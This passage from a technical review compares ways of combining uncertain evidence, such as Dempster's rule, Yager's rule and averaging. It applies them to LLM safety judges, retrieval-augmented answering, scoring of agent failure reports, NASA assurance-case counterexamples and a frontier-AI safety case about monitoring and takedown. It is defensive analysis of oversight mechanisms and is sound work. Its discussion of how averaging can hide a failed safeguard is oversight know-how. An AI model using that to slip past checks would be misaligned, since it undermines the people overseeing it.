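*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tested Dempster's rule on far fewer sources. It used eight datasets to compare systems that decide whether a language model's response is safe. One system follows the method of the JailJudge framework (Liu and colleagues, 2024) and uses Dempster's rule to combine the verdicts of three judges. Another uses a single judge that reasons before it answers.

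| Underlying model | One reasoning judge | Three judges, Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The figures are average accuracies. On individual datasets, the three judges scored between 2 points lower and 5 points higher than the single judge. The datasets had only 50 to 450 examples each, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

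A simple way to turn a judge's score into masses is to split 0.9 between "harmful" and "safe" according to the score and leave 0.1 uncommitted. Suppose three judges rate how likely a response is to be harmful at 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4. Dempster's rule then gives "harmful" about five times the mass of "safe", although two of the three judges lean toward "safe". The plain average, 0.6, also points to "harmful". With so few judges, the rule often behaves like a vote that gives more weight to confident judges, so a large difference in accuracy between the rule and averaging would be surprising.

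This conversion also assigns the same uncommitted mass to every judge, so the fused result does not reflect how much evidence the judges had.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combination rule, because Suleymanov and colleagues did not report a majority vote or an average of the same three verdicts. All three judges also ran on one model and read the same response, so they probably shared many errors, and a rule that assumes independent sources cannot correct shared errors. Accuracy reflects only the final verdict, so it cannot show whether the uncommitted mass was a useful warning.

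### Keeping some of the conflict as uncertainty

*EVIDENTIALRAG* (Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha, 2026) applies belief functions to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers questions using documents that a search system has found. Its system retrieves five passages. A small model reads each one, identifies the answer it supports and scores the evidence for every candidate answer.

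With M candidate answers and an evidence score e for each, the masses are

m(answer) = e / (M + sum of all scores), m(frame) = M / (M + sum of all scores)

This is subjective logic's formula for counts of evidence, with the constant W equal to the number of candidates. An irrelevant passage has scores near 0, so its mass function is almost vacuous. The system also uses an almost vacuous mass function when the small model's output is unreadable and software cannot repair it. However, the uncommitted mass grows with the number of candidates. A passage with a score of 8 for one answer leaves 0.2 uncommitted if there are two candidates but 0.38 if there are five.

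The system then combines the passages one at a time. A parameter λ sets the share of the conflict K that goes to the whole frame, and the rest goes to the answers in proportion to their existing support. The table shows the results for three values of λ when the engineer and the judge disagree about the backup deletion and K is 0.48.

| λ | Safe | Harmful | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
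| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| 1 (Yager's rule) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

EvidentialRAG uses 0.6. It answers directly if the final uncommitted mass is below 0.35, explains that the sources disagree if the mass is between 0.35 and 0.65, and declines to answer if it is above 0.65. The engineer and the judge would fall just inside the middle range.

Hossain and colleagues tested different rules on questions with ambiguous or contradictory sources. They counted a response as a hallucination if it had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The third column gives the share of conflicts that the system described without settling on one answer.

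| Rule | Responses with hallucinations | Conflicts handled well | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 45.6% | 31.2% | 0.195 |
| Averaging | 47.2% | 36.5% | 0.178 |
| λ = 0 | 42.1% | 38.4% | 0.182 |
| λ = 0.6 | 34.8% | 51.2% | 0.122 |
| λ = 1 (Yager) | 35.2% | 49.8% | 0.128 |

The best competing system, Corrective RAG, hallucinated in 45.3 percent of responses and handled 35.2 percent of conflicts well. It was slightly more accurate on ordinary questions from the same benchmark, getting 54.1 percent exactly right against 53.8 percent.

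These tests isolate the combination rule better than Saka's do, because the passages, scoring model and answering model stay the same. Moving conflict to the whole frame clearly helped, but the new rule did not beat Yager's by more than the margin of error. The thresholds may also have favored the new rule, because Hossain and colleagues chose 0.35 and 0.65 on validation data and report no separate thresholds for the other rules. Dempster's rule leaves less mass uncommitted, so a system that uses it reaches those thresholds less often and answers directly more often.

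Some of the improvement remains unexplained. When Hossain and colleagues raised the thresholds to 0.50 and 0.80, the system declined to answer 28.4 percent of the time instead of 39.2 percent, and hallucinations fell from 34.8 to 32.1 percent. If uncertainty were helping mainly by stopping unsupported answers, hallucinations should have risen when the system declined less often.

### A simpler score for dependent evidence

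Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, considered Dempster–Shafer combination and decided against it. GSAR evaluates the reports that teams of AI agents write about computer failures. An LLM judge sorts each claim in a report into one of four groups: grounded in evidence, ungrounded, contradicted, or complementary, meaning a valid additional perspective. Each claim has a weight that reflects its type of evidence, so the direct output of a tool counts for more than a model's inference. Adding up the weights in each group gives

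score = (grounded + complementary) / (grounded + complementary + ungrounded + ρ × contradicted)

where ρ sets the penalty for contradictions. A report with a score of at least 0.80 goes ahead. Between 0.65 and 0.80, a model rewrites the summary, and below 0.65 the agents investigate again.

Kamelhar gives two reasons for not using full Dempster–Shafer combination: tool outputs from one investigation are not independent, and modeling their dependence or combining all the masses would be intractable at this scale. Saka's court cases have the same dependence problem. Whether combination is intractable depends on the frame, the set of possibilities being considered. For one claim that is either true or false, Dempster's rule needs only a few multiplications per source. But 20 claims considered together have more than a million combinations of true and false, and a mass function can assign weight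 to any set of those combinations.

GSAR's score does not use Dempster's rule, but it does not model dependence between claims either. Three claims that rest on the same tool output still add three weights. Kamelhar tested the score on a fact-checking dataset, where removing the penalty for contradictions raised the average score by 0.058 with each of three judges. The tests did not include Dempster's rule, so they do not show how omitting it affects GSAR.

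GSAR also treats missing evidence as even odds, giving a report with no claims a score of 0.5, which Kamelhar describes as neutral. Since 0.5 is below 0.65, the agents then investigate again, just as they would if half the weight of a report's claims were ungrounded. Investigating again may be sensible in both cases, but an operator cannot tell from the score alone which one occurred. The judge can separately report that it is abstaining, which would distinguish the two cases.

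### How one failed safeguard disappears in an average

A safety case is an assurance case that argues that a system is safe enough to use. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in such arguments. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a related theory, five used Bayesian networks and one used weighted averages. They found counterexamples to nine of the methods. For the other three, they found no published example that they could reproduce or use as a starting point.

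One counterexample concerns a 2013 method by Ayoub and colleagues, in which an expert assigns each piece of evidence one mass for the claim, one against it and one uncommitted. The method combines these masses with Dempster's rule when several pieces of evidence support the same claim, and averages them when an argument covers separate hazards.

Suppose a system has 21 hazards. For each of the first 20, the evidence that engineers have eliminated it is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). For the last hazard, an analysis of possible faults gives (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and testing gives (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The calculation has three steps:

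1. Dempster's rule combines the analysis and the testing into (0.815, 0.111, 0.074).
2. Operating records then show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety limit allows. Their masses are (0.05, 0.90, 0.05), and adding them with Dempster's rule gives (0.326, 0.660, 0.014).
3. Averaging over all 21 hazards gives the claim that the system is safe a belief of 0.777, down from 0.801 without the operating records.

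The method would still accept the argument, although the records show that one hazard is out of control. The error comes from the averaging, not from Dempster's rule. The rule cut the belief that the last hazard was under control from 0.815 to 0.326, but the method then averaged this result with 20 better ones. An oversight pipeline that averaged 21 checks would hide a single alarm in the same way.

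Average belief also depends on how analysts divide the hazards. In another variant, a mistake has invalidated the proof for hazard 20, and the average belief is 0.765. Merging the first 19 hazards into one leaves three items to average. Graydon and Holloway report that this lowers belief to 0.079, but that figure comes from dividing by 21 instead of 3, and the correct value is 0.555. With that value, the argument might pass the method's informal test, but merging hazards still changes belief when the evidence stays the same. Giving the merged hazard 19 times the weight of the others would prevent this.

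Multiplying beliefs can cause the opposite problem. A method by Cyra and Górski does this when an argument holds only if every hazard is under control. In one example with 20 hazards, an assessor was certain about four, very confident about 13 and highly confident about three. The method gave very low confidence that the system was safe, about the same as when one hazard had almost no supporting evidence.

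Bayesian networks also produced implausible results. In one network, when confidence that engineers had found all the hazards fell from 99.9 to 0.1 percent, confidence in safety fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

Only two of the 12 methods had any empirical assessment. Cyra and Górski asked 31 students to judge short arguments and used their answers to set the method's parameters. The method's results typically differed from those same answers by about one step on a verbal scale. In the other study, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed after a presentation that a method would make assessments more accurate, but the study did not measure the method's accuracy.

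Graydon and Holloway argue that nobody should approve a critical system on the basis of these calculations without better evidence, though they do not conclude that the underlying theories are wrong. They suggest testing whether different analysts get similar results, whether equivalent arguments for the same system produce similar results, and whether systems assigned higher confidence have fewer accidents.

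### The same void evidence entered in two ways

The invalid proof is also a rare test of how to enter missing evidence. Someone gave the proof software incorrect premises, so the proof shows nothing about hazard 20. Graydon and Holloway first entered it as strong evidence against safety, much like zero trust. They repeated the calculation in a brief note, leaving most of the belief mass uncommitted, and said this might be more appropriate.

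The table gives their results for the average. The last column uses Dempster's rule with the same two entries, which replace the operating records for the last hazard.

| Entry (for, against, uncommitted) | Belief in safety, averaged over 21 hazards | Belief that the last hazard is under control, Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against: (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 0.765 | 0.33 |
| Stated ignorance: (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.765 | 0.82 |

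Under averaging, the choice of entry does not affect belief in safety, because both entries assign 0.05 to the claim. The mass against safety falls from 0.139 to 0.098, and the uncommitted mass rises by the same amount. Under Dempster's rule, the choice determines whether the hazard appears to be under control.

The tests on AI judgments did not compare ways of entering a missing verdict. Saka changed the combination rule, as did Hossain and colleagues, while Suleymanov and colleagues compared whole judging systems. EvidentialRAG enters unreadable output as near-ignorance, but Hossain and colleagues did not test entering it as zero trust or even odds. Such a test would be simple to run. Researchers could delete some judges' verdicts from labeled cases, enter each missing verdict as near-ignorance, zero trust and even odds in turn under the same combination rule, and count the wrong releases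 and blocks. They would need to delete verdicts at random in one run and more often for harmful actions in another, because a missing verdict is evidence of harm only in the second case.

### Confidence without belief functions

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) offers a probabilistic alternative. In Assurance 2.0, reviewers first look for reasons the argument might fail and resolve them. They then check that each claim follows logically from the claims below it. Only if the argument passes both stages do they assign it a numerical confidence, which is their subjective probability that its main claim is true. Bloomfield and Rushby object that belief-function methods use a single calculation to judge logic, counterevidence and strength.

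The right formula depends on how the supporting claims relate to each other. Suppose testing makes reviewers 95 percent confident that a program contains no unreachable code, and a separate analysis of the code makes them 90 percent confident. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts of 5 and 10 percent multiply to 0.5 percent, and confidence rises to 99.5 percent.

Dempster's rule gives the same figure if the 5 and 10 percent are uncommitted. The methods differ when part of the doubt is evidence against the claim. For the fault analysis and testing in the NASA example, multiplying the doubts of 0.3 and 0.5 gives a combined doubt of 0.15, or a confidence of 0.85, whereas Dempster's rule gives a confidence of 0.815. Assurance 2.0 requires reviewers to resolve the contrary evidence before they calculate anything.

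Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by the reviewers' confidence in the argument's conditions. If reviewers are only 90 percent sure that the two methods are independent, the calculation is 0.9 × 99.5, or about 89.6 percent, which is less than the 95 percent from testing alone. But testing still gives 95 percent confidence if the methods are dependent, so a less pessimistic calculation would be 0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95, or about 99 percent.

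Bloomfield and Rushby reply to the NASA counterexamples that a claim with a confidence of 0.05 would never count as true, so reviewers would reject the argument before any average could hide the problem. This is a good reason to check each claim separately, but the protection comes from that check and not from their formula for separate hazards, which is also a weighted average and would give the same 0.765 with equal weights. The reply also relies on reviewers noticing the weak claim, and the method sets no numerical limit below which a claim fails.

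### A safety case for a frontier AI system

A 2025 study by Barrett and colleagues applied the earlier formulas of Assurance 2.0 to a safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Part of the argument claims that a dangerous AI function would go out of service within a week. It rests on three supporting claims, with these confidence estimates:

- Monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within one day (48 percent).
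- The developers update the safety case within five days of detection (81 percent).
- They take the system offline within one day of finding that the main safety claim is false (56 percent).

Bloomfield and Rushby recalculated the result. The table applies their formulas for different relationships to the same three estimates.

| Relationship between the claims | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
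| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts, but at least 0 | 0% |
| All necessary, each estimated given the earlier ones | Product | 22% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the risk | Average | 62% |
| One covers everything that the others cover | Highest estimate | 81% |
| Independent support for the same conclusion | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 96% |

Here the steps follow one another, so Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the three estimates and get 22 percent. They consider this product exact because the second and third estimates already assume that the earlier steps succeeded. An analyst who mistook the steps for independent safeguards would get 96 percent from the same estimates.

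The 22 percent is the probability of meeting all three deadlines, but the developers could miss one and still remove the function within a week. This could happen if detection took two days but the update took only three. The product is therefore a lower limit on confidence in the main claim, and a better estimate would need probabilities for the total time.

By the standards of Assurance 2.0, the argument should probably not have reached the numerical stage, because reviewers who are only 48 percent confident that monitoring detects every new attack in time have little reason to accept that claim as true. The calculation can still help them decide what to improve. The product would rise to 41 percent if confidence in detection rose to 90 percent, but only to 24 percent if confidence in the update did.
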